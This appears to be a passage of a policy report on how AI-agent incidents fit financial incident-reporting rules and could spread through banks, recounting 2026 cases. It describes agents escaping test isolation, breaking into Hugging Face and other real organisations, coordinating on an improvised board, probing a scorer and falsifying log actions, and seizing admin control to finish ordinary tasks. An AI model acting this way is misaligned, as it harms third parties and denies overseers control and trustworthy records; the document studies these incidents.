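The contact points exist, and the authorities have held drills and a workshop. The ESRB saw nothing that prevents the framework from operating, but it found unresolved questions about what authorities may share and how the framework fits with others. It also said the framework needs more resources and would benefit from a clear, shared mandate. The report's overall grade of "largely compliant" covers only the ESAs' work on listing these obstacles, so it sounds more reassuring than it should. The assessors thought even that list was rather theoretical and doubted it was detailed enough to support a new law.

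### How an agent incident could slip through

In the earlier example, a bank's agent altered 20,000 ledger entries over ten days. This affected at most 0.4% of the bank's clients and 0.1% of its transactions, far below DORA's thresholds, and the service never went down. But the incident lasted longer than 24 hours, because the bank must count from the first trace in its logs, and the false balances would probably pass the data threshold. Together, these would make it a major incident, so the DORA criteria work better for slow corruption than one might expect.

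But the reporting clock starts only when the bank becomes aware of the problem, and by then the agent's ten days have passed. The rules are also open to some argument. They define a loss of integrity as a "non-authorised modification" of data, and the agent had permission to correct discrepancies. A lawyer could claim that its changes were authorised but badly made, although a supervisor would be unlikely to accept that for long.

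The Commission explains the special rule for intruders by saying that intrusions need to count even when their effects are not yet known. The same reasoning applies to a bank's own agent that has exceeded its authority, but because the agent's access was legitimate, the incident counts only if the bank finds that it has passed two thresholds. A bank that has found an agent writing data where it shouldn't, and hasn't yet measured the damage, may not be obliged to report it.

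Small incidents with a common cause are harder to catch. DORA requires a firm to combine incidents that happen at least twice in six months and appear to have the same root cause, and most firms must check for these every month. Two small failures by a payment agent, one in April and one in June, can therefore count as one major incident. But the rule applies only within a single firm. Suppose forty banks in one country use the same faulty model, and at each one the agent locks 3,000 of 100,000 clients out of their accounts for 90 minutes. No bank passes the client or downtime threshold, although 120,000 people across the country have lost access, enough to pass the client threshold at a single bank. Press coverage would put each bank over one threshold, but one is not enough to make the incident major.

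The American definition would let officials treat all forty as one incident, and PPD-41 makes investigators responsible for linking related incidents, but they can only do so once they know about them. The Cyber Monitoring Centre also looks across organisations, but the losses from 90 minutes of locked accounts might not reach its £100 million threshold.

A third difficulty arises when the agent belongs to a company outside finance. Almost a third of the major incidents in 2025 began with a failure at a third party. Under DORA, suppliers can sometimes report on behalf of all the firms affected. The ESAs also directly oversee the most important suppliers, and designated 19 technology providers in 2025 (Sikder, 2026, *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*). Neither measure helps much if an agent arrives from a company the bank has never dealt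 with, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

If those agents had broken into a bank, the bank would have had to decide whether access that no person intended was "malicious". Malicious access would make the incident major at once. Otherwise, the incident would have to pass two other thresholds. The bank wouldn't know who was behind the intrusion and would sensibly report an attack. The agents' developer might have less to report under SB 53. Quiet access to a bank's records injures nobody and is unlikely to destroy $1 billion of property, so the developer's duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived it in the way the law describes.

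The two companies might also report to authorities that don't share the reports with each other. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports in the EU, but the law firm Taylor Wessing's list of the regimes it would cover includes DORA and not the AI Act. The financial trade body AFME adds that the legal requirements behind the reports would stay the same. A bank's report on strange changes to its ledger and a developer's report on a misbehaving model could therefore go to different authorities, with nobody aware that they describe the same agent.

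## What AI agents did outside their instructions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that agents in their own security tests had exceeded their authority and acted against real companies or people. The reports give dates and counts, and some quote the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. But each organisation was describing its own mistake, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models involved, so the dates are probably more reliable than the explanations.

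### Inside Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got into its assigned target. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

Both barriers failed. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for the site, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging.

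Schneier (2026) points out in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggest a connection to the evaluations.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the other agents on the board.

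Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

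OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so 1,200 is a small minority. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The 90% figure is more worrying for an operator with many agents, because it suggests that one agent's discovery can quickly change what the others do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. This looks like a common-mode failure, in which similar components fail in the same way, except that these agents could also communicate.

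The investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact the report, although the investigators say the report mentions every important redaction. They had too many transcripts to read, so they gave most of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that its reviews often adopted the agents' point of view. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had falsified. These were small trials aimed at the scorer, and the investigators saw no agent successfully erase its earlier record. Still, some agents have tried to forge the logs that an operator might use to reconstruct an incident.

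### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of an internal service that supplies them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity took the service down. Staff discovered the administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating. Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have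 led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them had already stopped early on 12 July, all at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs but do not know what it was, so luck may have limited the attack as much as detection did.

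Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose system it was. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines, and did the analysis in hours when they say it would usually have taken days. A bank or utility that expects to use AI in an investigation would want to check for this problem beforehand.

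OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to a different group of agents that had broken into the company's own research infrastructure. On 20 July, while investigating that intrusion, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files and connected the two events. It told the public the next day. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is true, an alert might not have prevented the breach, because the right people also received the June alert and let the run continue.

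### Three organisations and a false simulation

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a Claude model got into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left them with internet access.

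The three models behaved differently once they came across signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time it recognised that the system was real, and each time it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to go further. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar said 2026.
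- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That is a fair account of the third case, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it no longer held its false belief. Either way, the agents were rogue, because Anthropic had no authority to permit an attack on someone else's database.

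Anthropic also cautiously notes that its newest model behaved best. But the three incidents were unrelated and the models faced different situations, so the comparison is very weak evidence of a trend.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident began on 25 July, while Anthropic was still dealing with its own. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 may have had more of the runs, so these counts don't show that it is more prone to such behaviour.

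All the attempts failed. AISI wrote in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that it knew of no resulting real-world harm. But AISI was surprised by how serious the behaviour was, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes it as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI listed as one possible cause that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

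AISI's rate of about one run in 12 is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of about one in 23,500, but Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted attempts. By Anthropic's measure, AISI would have had no incidents. AISI also gave every agent internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained it. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in general.

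A later AISI test allows a cleaner comparison between models because it took place entirely in simulation. With OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off, GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra's rate is more than four times as high, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that newer models will behave better. But Astra's rate could also be higher because it was better at hacking, even if the two models attempted attacks equally often. A developer needs to know which explanation is right to decide what to fix, though the difference matters little to a potential victim.

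Other cases involved government systems. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, and that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Neither case is known to have interrupted a service.

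### How long it took to notice

The table counts days from the first day of each incident. If the agents' owner and the victim noticed the incident at different times, the table gives both times.

| Incident | What the agents reached | Who noticed | Days to detection | Days to public disclosure | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, from 26 June | Administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI | 1 to the first alert, 9 to recognising a compromise | 61 at most | The internal service, for about a day |
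| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 41 production machines, credentials, private code, some internal data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 2 for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 5 for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Credentials and several hundred database rows | Anthropic | At least 85 for the earliest | At least 91 for the earliest | None known |
| AISI's tests, from 25 July | Nothing, because the attempts failed | AISI | 3 | 10 | None known |

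Anthropic's long delay is the most troubling entry. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything, so they might never have found out if OpenAI's announcement hadn't prompted Anthropic to look. Until then, Anthropic had complete transcripts of every run but no reason to read them, and the victims apparently lacked adequate monitoring.

The cases that were detected quickly are only moderately reassuring. During a hacking test, AISI took up to three days to notice strange traffic, though Cyber Daily reports that it began investigating within an hour of noticing it. Hugging Face took about two days, but the agents had spread through its servers in under 13 hours. Both organisations know AI well, so a regional bank or a small electricity company would probably do no better.

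OpenAI also detected the incident in stages. It had an alert after one day, learned after nine days that the agents had taken over its package service, and understood only later that they were coordinating. An operator that measures its performance by the time to the first alert would have considered the detection in June a success.

No agent in the table stopped a critical function. The only known loss of service was the 4 July outage of OpenAI's package service, which nobody outside the company needed. Agents used the service so heavily that it failed, though none seems to have intended this. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" either.

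### Does this only happen in hacking tests?

A sceptic would say these incidents were artefacts of how the tests worked. The agents hacked because their tasks involved hacking. The developers had removed some of the safeguards that customers get, OpenAI had set impossible tasks by mistake, and Anthropic had misinformed its models about where they were.

OpenAI's figures support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later reran the evaluation with the instructions and software setup that its customers use, and the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A separate reviewing model, which OpenAI recommends to customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. On these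 figures, a company that buys an agent for its accounts department gets something much safer than what attacked Hugging Face.

A hundredfold reduction may still leave a problem for an operator with many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that agents exceed their authority in 5% of runs without safeguards and in 0.05% with them. A bank whose agents do 20,000 jobs a day would then have ten incidents a day. OpenAI measured the reduction on hacking challenges, which few bank jobs resemble. The real number is therefore probably far smaller, but the measurement doesn't provide a rate for ordinary work.

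The better evidence against the sceptical reading comes from May, before the July tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to break into the package service to get online. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note in the service asking other agents for the file. Another agent, told to give a social media post a particular update time, found no button for setting it, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way.

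None of these tasks involved hacking. In each, a file or tool was missing, which is common in office work. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the agent for succeeding in such cases, and that this kind of probing became more frequent during one training run behind the research model. The gym assistant that altered a booking system was not part of a security test, although the evidence for that case is a single news report.

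The sceptical reading explains the severity of the July attack quite well, since hundreds of capable agents would be unlikely to have spent a weekend inside another company's systems without a hacking benchmark. It explains less well why agents break rules at all, because they also did so to fill in a spreadsheet. An operator probably has more to fear from an agent that can't find a contract than from one that decides to attack a competitor. The agent that can't find a contract might only alter a record it has access to, but that was enough to cause the trouble with the bank's ledger.

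Whether or not the tests predict anything about deployment, they also harmed real companies. Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. He adds that the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

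After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's disclosure five days later strengthens the case for a pattern only slightly, because AISI was testing the same companies' models on the same kind of task.

### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful experiment would test the effects of the task and the safeguards separately. Researchers could give the same models hacking challenges and ordinary office jobs, and run each with customer safeguards on and off. Every group should include some impossible jobs, and researchers should plainly state the limits of the agent's authority. If agents exceeded those limits only in hacking challenges, the sceptics would be right. If an agent processing invoices also forged an approval when it couldn't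 find one, banks would have a reason to worry now.

Such an experiment needs many runs to rule out rare incidents. When researchers see no incidents in *n* independent runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Seeing none in 122 runs would therefore rule out only rates above about 2.5%. To rule out a rate of one incident in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs without an incident.

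The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate either question, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, because all three were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. The question about training is especially important for banks and utilities, because if the tendency comes from rewarding agents for getting round obstacles, it could appear in any product built on the same training, whatever the customer uses it for.

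Records from agents already at work would be the most direct evidence. The hypothetical bank with 20,000 jobs a day would complete the 30,000 runs by the second day. But a run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a violation, and the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing, in at least one case for three months or more. Operators would have to check a random sample of finished jobs, including those that raised no alarm, against each agent's permissions, and publish how many they checked and how many went wrong.

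## Banks: from a faulty agent to a loss of confidence

An AI agent that exceeds its authority at a bank could stop outgoing payments, or alter so many records that staff have to stop them. The bank's customers would notice first. The harm could then spread to customers of other banks if those banks were relying on the missing payments, if they use the same supplier or AI model, or if their depositors panic and withdraw their money.

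### When a large bank stops paying

American banks make most of their large payments to one another through Fedwire, a system run by the Federal Reserve. Each payment moves reserves, the money a bank keeps in its account at the Fed. Banks plan each day's payments around the money they expect to receive. Suppose Bank B starts with $1 billion, expects $3 billion from Bank A by noon and owes Bank C $3.5 billion by three o'clock. If an agent has blocked Bank A's payments, Bank B is $2.5 billion short and must borrow the money or pay late. If it pays late, Bank C is short as well, even though it has no dealings with Bank A.

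In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used records of every Fedwire payment in 2018 to estimate how far this would spread. For each day, they deleted all the payments sent by one of the five most active banks, left everything else unchanged, and recalculated what every other bank would have held that evening. The disabled bank still receives money, because Fedwire completes a payment when the sender requests it and needs nothing from the recipient. It therefore accumulates reserves that it can't pass on.

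In the study, another bank counted as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. For example, a bank that usually ends the day with $10 billion in reserves, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, becomes impaired below $8 billion. An impaired bank is unusually short of cash but not close to failing.

On average, stopping one of the five banks impaired only 6% of the others, but these held 38% of the assets. Large banks mostly pay other large banks, and the top five sent close to half of all payments by value. The journal version published two years later, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), gave the average share of assets as 31%. On either figure, a problem at one bank would impair roughly a third of the banking system by assets.

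The damage can also be concentrated in one area. In Ohio, where a few heavily connected banks hold much of the money, the impaired banks held an average of 53% of the market.

If the bank stays disabled, the amount needed to restore the impaired banks to their thresholds would grow from $122 billion after one day to about $1 trillion after five. The five-day figure assumes that everyone else keeps paying as usual and that no authority steps in, which Eisenbach and colleagues admit is unlikely.

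They also ran a version in which a bank reacts by stopping payments for the rest of the day once its shortfall exceeds its worst of 2018. This hoarding raised the number of impaired banks only slightly, but the withheld payments came to about three quarters of a day's US GDP, not counting those of the bank that had failed first. The comparison with GDP overstates the loss to the economy, because most of the withheld payments were transfers between financial firms, though some were wages and bills.

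Finally, they estimated how much more damage an attacker could do by picking the day. Attacking on a predictably busy date increased the impact by about 11%. An attacker who knew the target's own payment patterns could increase it by about 25%, and one who somehow knew the whole network's patterns could increase it by 63%. A faulty agent doesn't choose when it fails, so it would usually do less harm than such an attacker. But some faults might appear only under an unusual workload, which in a bank often means a busy day.

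Although Eisenbach and colleagues wrote about cyberattacks, their calculation doesn't depend on what stopped the payments. Whether it applies to an agent depends mostly on whether the bank would stay disabled all day, as the calculation assumes. If an agent has only blocked payments, staff can cancel its keys and release the queued payments, perhaps within an hour. A full day is more plausible if the agent has corrupted records. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank that no longer trusts its data has good reason to send nothing until it has checked.

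### Banks that fail together

Eisenbach and colleagues also used regulators' client lists to study a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks. If all its clients stopped sending payments on the same day, on average banks holding 60% of assets would be impaired. This figure appears to include the clients themselves, while the 38% excludes the bank that failed first, so the two aren't directly comparable.

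On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, a group of small banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could have impaired one of the five giant banks by stopping payments together. The number rises to 180 days when the group can include the American branches of foreign banks, which often have few assets but send a great deal of money. However, the economists searched for the most damaging group each day, and the customers of a real supplier would rarely be exactly that group.

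A shared AI model poses the same danger only where agents built on it can stop payments, or can do enough damage that the banks stop payments themselves. The kind of fraud agent that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described could stop payments, because a bad rule could refuse many genuine ones. If several banks used the same model and no longer had people approve each new rule, they could all start refusing the same customers at the same time.

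### Why a solvent bank can fail

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than it owes. It can still run out of cash, because depositors can ask for their money at any time, while borrowers repay their loans over years.

A bank with $100 billion of deposits might have $20 billion in cash and assets it can sell at once, and $88 billion in sound loans, a surplus of $8 billion over its deposits. If depositors withdraw $20 billion, the bank can pay them all. After that it has to sell loans in a hurry, and buyers who know this might offer 85 cents on the dollar. Each dollar it raises then uses up about $1.18 of loans. The $8 billion surplus is gone once the bank has raised about $45 billion this way, bringing total withdrawals to about $65 billion. Anybody who hasn't withdrawn by then can't get all their money back.

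So a depositor who believes the loans are sound but expects others to run is right to run too, even though the bank would have repaid everyone if they had all waited.

Runs have tended to bring down banks that were already weak. The lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures* summarise research which found that banks that failed in the 1930 crisis had less capital than the survivors, held more assets that were hard to sell and relied more on large institutional lenders. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had heavy losses on its bonds before the run, and most of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance. Withdrawals on 9 March are usually put at $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. An agent incident would therefore be most dangerous at a bank that depositors had other reasons to doubt.

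An outage also changes how a run works, because a bank whose payment systems are down can't pay out, so customers gain less from being first in the queue. But Eisenbach and colleagues point out that customers may run on the parts of the bank that still work. News of an attack could also lead people to withdraw from unaffected banks. This may be sensible, because if the attacked bank's trouble came from a supplier, their own bank may well use the same one.

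### The study of cyber runs

In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) looked at whether the largest American banks had enough cash to survive this. Darrell Duffie is a finance professor at Stanford, and Joshua Younger then worked at JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample. They focused mainly on wholesale deposits, the large balances that companies, investment funds and other institutions keep at banks. These customers need their money every day to make payments, so losing access for even a few days would be serious.

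The liquidity coverage ratio requires large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress. It assumes that 25% to 40% of unsecured wholesale money will leave in that time. Duffie and Younger thought a cyber run would be larger and faster than that. Long relationships make customers slower to abandon a bank they fear may fail, but a company that moves its money because it might be locked out can do so without implying any criticism of its bank.

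The 12 institutions in the sample had $2.8 trillion of wholesale deposits in the third quarter of 2018, and their easily sold assets were worth 78% of that. Reserves, which a bank can use within the day, covered about 25% of the deposits. For custody banks, which look after securities for investors, total coverage was closer to 50%.

Duffie and Younger tested an average bank of the largest kind against three 30-day runs, each fastest at the start. The bank easily survived losing 24% of its wholesale deposits, roughly the rate used in the rule, and also survived losing 50%. A 75% loss left moderate shortfalls, which it could have covered by borrowing against its bonds. They call the scenarios "purely illustrative", and nobody knows how fast a real cyber run would be. The data also predate the run on Silicon Valley Bank, which wasn't in the sample and lost as much in one day as the bank in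 the mildest scenario lost in a month.

Duffie and Younger were less confident about payments than about the banks. Companies that withdrew their deposits from banks would probably move the cash to money market funds that hold government debt. The funds are large enough to take it, but they aren't connected directly to the payment system and can't borrow from the Fed during the day, so a company could have all its money somewhere safe and still struggle to pay its staff. Duffie and Younger suggested an "emergency payment node", a very simple bank that would only process payments and would open only in a crisis.

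Based on the study's evidence, a cyber run is more likely to slow payments than to bring down one of the largest banks. The study did not cover smaller banks.

### What the authorities warned of in 2026

In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, sent on 31 August 2026, Andrew Bailey (2026), who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned about a possible disorderly fall in markets and about frontier AI models. In a press release, the FSB (2026) described the models' potential effect on cyber risk as "the most immediate concern". This probably means the most immediate of the risks from frontier AI, rather than of all threats to global finance, as some headlines took it to mean, since Bailey also wrote at length about debt and overvalued shares.

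He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and financial firms to ensure that they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. As the FSB summarises it, the letter covers what powerful models could do to banks from outside, but not the agents that banks run themselves.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, discussed a wider range of risks in a speech in Milan on 16 November, though he called himself an optimist about AI and was giving only his own views. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists his concerns, which include traders' models all reacting alike, attackers using AI, rogue agents exploiting weaknesses in the financial system, agents that banks can't identify, and legitimate agents that speed up bank runs. The Fed had just reported that 87% of the people it surveyed about financial stability named AI as a risk. But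 CNA says they were thinking of cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the figure doesn't show that they were worried about agents.

AI agents could also speed up bank runs. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr noted that until now a customer has had to order each transfer. An agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could raise cash or a regulator could intervene.

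Warnings like these put three rather different dangers together.

In an AI-aided attack, someone intends to do harm and can plan for it. No attack comparable to the Hugging Face intrusion is publicly known to have hit a bank.

A bank's own faulty agent has no such plan, but it can go unnoticed for days because its access is legitimate, and other banks' agents may have the same fault. There is no public case of this at a large bank either.

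Customers' agents can cause a bank run without any breach or mistake. Each agent does what its owner asked, so none of them is rogue. Such a run is a financial stability problem, and better security wouldn't prevent it, because the bank has a duty to carry out valid instructions.

The dangers can also trigger one another. If a faulty agent stopped Bank A's payments, the agents of Bank A's customers could treat the delay as a sign of trouble. If Bank B then paid late because it was waiting for Bank A, its customers' agents could do the same.

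### Ten hours or ten minutes

How long a bank can survive a run depends on how fast the money leaves. The bank described earlier has $100 billion of deposits and $20 billion it can use at once. If people in an ordinary run withdraw 2% of the original deposits every hour, roughly the pace at Silicon Valley Bank on its worst day, the $20 billion lasts ten hours. If agents control 30% of the deposits and move all of that money out at a steady rate over 15 minutes, they withdraw $2 billion a minute, and the $20 billion lasts ten minutes.

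| Who withdraws | Pace | Time until the $20 billion is gone |
|---|---|---|
| People only | $2 billion an hour | 10 hours |
| Agents controlling 30% of deposits | $2 billion a minute | 10 minutes |
| Agents controlling 15%, then people | $15 billion in 15 minutes, then $2 billion an hour | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Agents controlling 30%, with a daily limit on each account | $5 billion a day | 4 days |

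The third row is probably the most useful because it shows that agents controlling 15% of the deposits can't exhaust a 20% buffer by themselves, however fast they are. A supervisor would therefore want to know what share of a bank's deposits agents can move, and how many of those agents would respond to the same signal.

The share is probably tiny now. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, an article on a German cryptocurrency news site, reports more than 138 million agent payments over one payment protocol, but most were very small sums for computing power or access to AI models. The share could grow quickly if banks or technology companies offered savings agents to ordinary customers. The liquidity rule sets the expected outflow of stable retail deposits at only 3% over 30 days, no doubt partly because most people don't go to the trouble of moving their savings, which wouldn't deter an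 agent.

The last row assumes a million accounts of $30,000 each, with a limit of $5,000 a day. Four days is enough time to arrange a loan or find a buyer. But the limit also stops customers from using their own money, and introducing one during a run would probably frighten people who hadn't been thinking of leaving.

Barr wants banks to authenticate agents strictly and verify the customer's consent to each action, mainly to protect against unauthorised agents. Infobae reports him saying that large banks already encounter agents that try to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks can't tell whether these agents are genuine or whether the customer agreed. He gave no names or numbers. Asking for consent each time would also slow a bank run, because a person would have to approve each transfer. But it would remove much of the convenience of using an agent, so banks and customers will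 be tempted to allow standing consent instead.

He also asked for technical limits on what an agent can do. A limit such as a daily cap is safer in the bank's payment system than in the customer's agent. BTC-ECHO describes research at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of the ten AI models tested could raise their own spending limits on a digital wallet without anyone's approval.

Without a way to identify agents, a bank would have no good option in a fast run. Blocking every agent it couldn't verify would deny customers their money, which is what they feared, and letting every agent through might mean paying thieves.

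### The case that the system would cope

There are good reasons to think an agent fault would stop well short of a crisis. The strongest is that the financial system has never had a systemic cyber incident, despite many attacks and some long outages. Even the ten-hour failure of the euro area's main payment system in February 2025 caused no bank run. This record is weak evidence about agents with authority over payments, because they are still rare, but banks' defences against a loss of confidence don't depend on what caused it.

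Deposit insurance is the first of these. In the US it covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households have little to gain by joining a run. Insurance does less to discourage an agent that moves money to earn more interest, because its owner wants the better rate whether or not the old bank is safe. It also leaves out the large company balances that Duffie and Younger studied.

Central banks can lend to a solvent bank that is short of cash. In 1985 an ordinary software fault, with no attacker involved, left the Bank of New York unable to deliver securities it had promised. Duffie and Younger recount that the Fed lent it $23 billion. The loan contained the problem, even though the bank was in the middle of the payment system. A loan would also work if an AI agent blocked a bank's payments for a day. It would be harder to arrange during a ten-minute run, because the central bank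 would first have to accept the bank's collateral. The bank could avoid this delay by pledging collateral in advance. If the example bank had already pledged its $88 billion of loans and could borrow 70% of their value, it would have another $61.6 billion available almost at once.

Eisenbach and colleagues mention that the authorities could also suspend liquidity requirements, declare a bank holiday, or certify that particular banks are unaffected. Certifying banks early could help a lot, since much of the damage in their account comes from not knowing which banks are affected. But officials would have to be sure, because if a certified bank turned out to have the same fault, nobody would trust the next certificate.

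Banks also compare their records daily with those of the firms they deal with, and keep protected copies of their data. A bank should therefore find most errors while they are small and be able to restore an earlier version of its data.

### When the records are wrong

Nearly all of this assumes that the bank knows what it owes, which it doesn't in the earlier example of the altered ledger. The assumption still holds if an outage makes the records unavailable for a day, because the balances will be right when the records come back.

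Central bank lending then solves only part of the problem, because the bank can borrow enough to pay everybody and still not know how much to pay each person. Eisenbach and colleagues make the same point about their trillion-dollar figure, since a loan can't show which customer a payment belongs to. The central bank may also hesitate to lend if it doubts the records of the loans it would take as security.

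Deposit insurance payouts slow down for a similar reason. The insurer covers a balance up to a limit, and it normally learns the balance from the bank. A customer with $40,000 is fully insured by law but may have to wait while someone confirms the balance. A family with rent due on Friday has reason to withdraw early if it expects such a wait, even if it is certain to get the money eventually.

Backups help if the bank finds the fault before overwriting its last good copy. A copy made every night includes that day's errors. When Duffie and Younger wrote in 2019, Sheltered Harbor, the American banking industry's scheme for storing protected copies, covered only about 70% of deposit accounts.

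Daily reconciliation is the most reliable defence, because it checks the bank's entries against other firms' records, which the agent couldn't reach. It works less well for entries with no outside party, such as interest, fees and transfers between two customers of the same bank. It also stops being independent if the bank assigns it to the agent that makes the entries, or to another agent on the same model. Banks will be tempted to do this, because matching records is tedious and agents seem well suited to it. Keeping reconciliation on separate, older software would be an inexpensive way to preserve its independence.

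### Starting from bare metal

In his letter, Bailey asks firms to be able to restore critical systems and data "from 'bare metal'", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. This means starting with machines that don't even have an operating system and reinstalling everything from sources the bank trusts.

The reason is that an intruder who has had administrator access could have hidden a program in any layer of the software. If the bank puts good data back on the same machines, the intruder may alter it again. Wiping the machines removes any program hidden above the level of the hardware, but it doesn't correct wrong entries in the data the bank reloads, so the bank also needs a clean copy of the ledger.

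The request therefore suits an attack better than a faulty agent. If a bank's own agent has misread dates, staff can cancel its access and correct the entries without rebuilding the operating system. But the bank may not know for weeks whether an outsider was behind the agent's behaviour, and if it can't rule that out, it may have to rebuild anyway.

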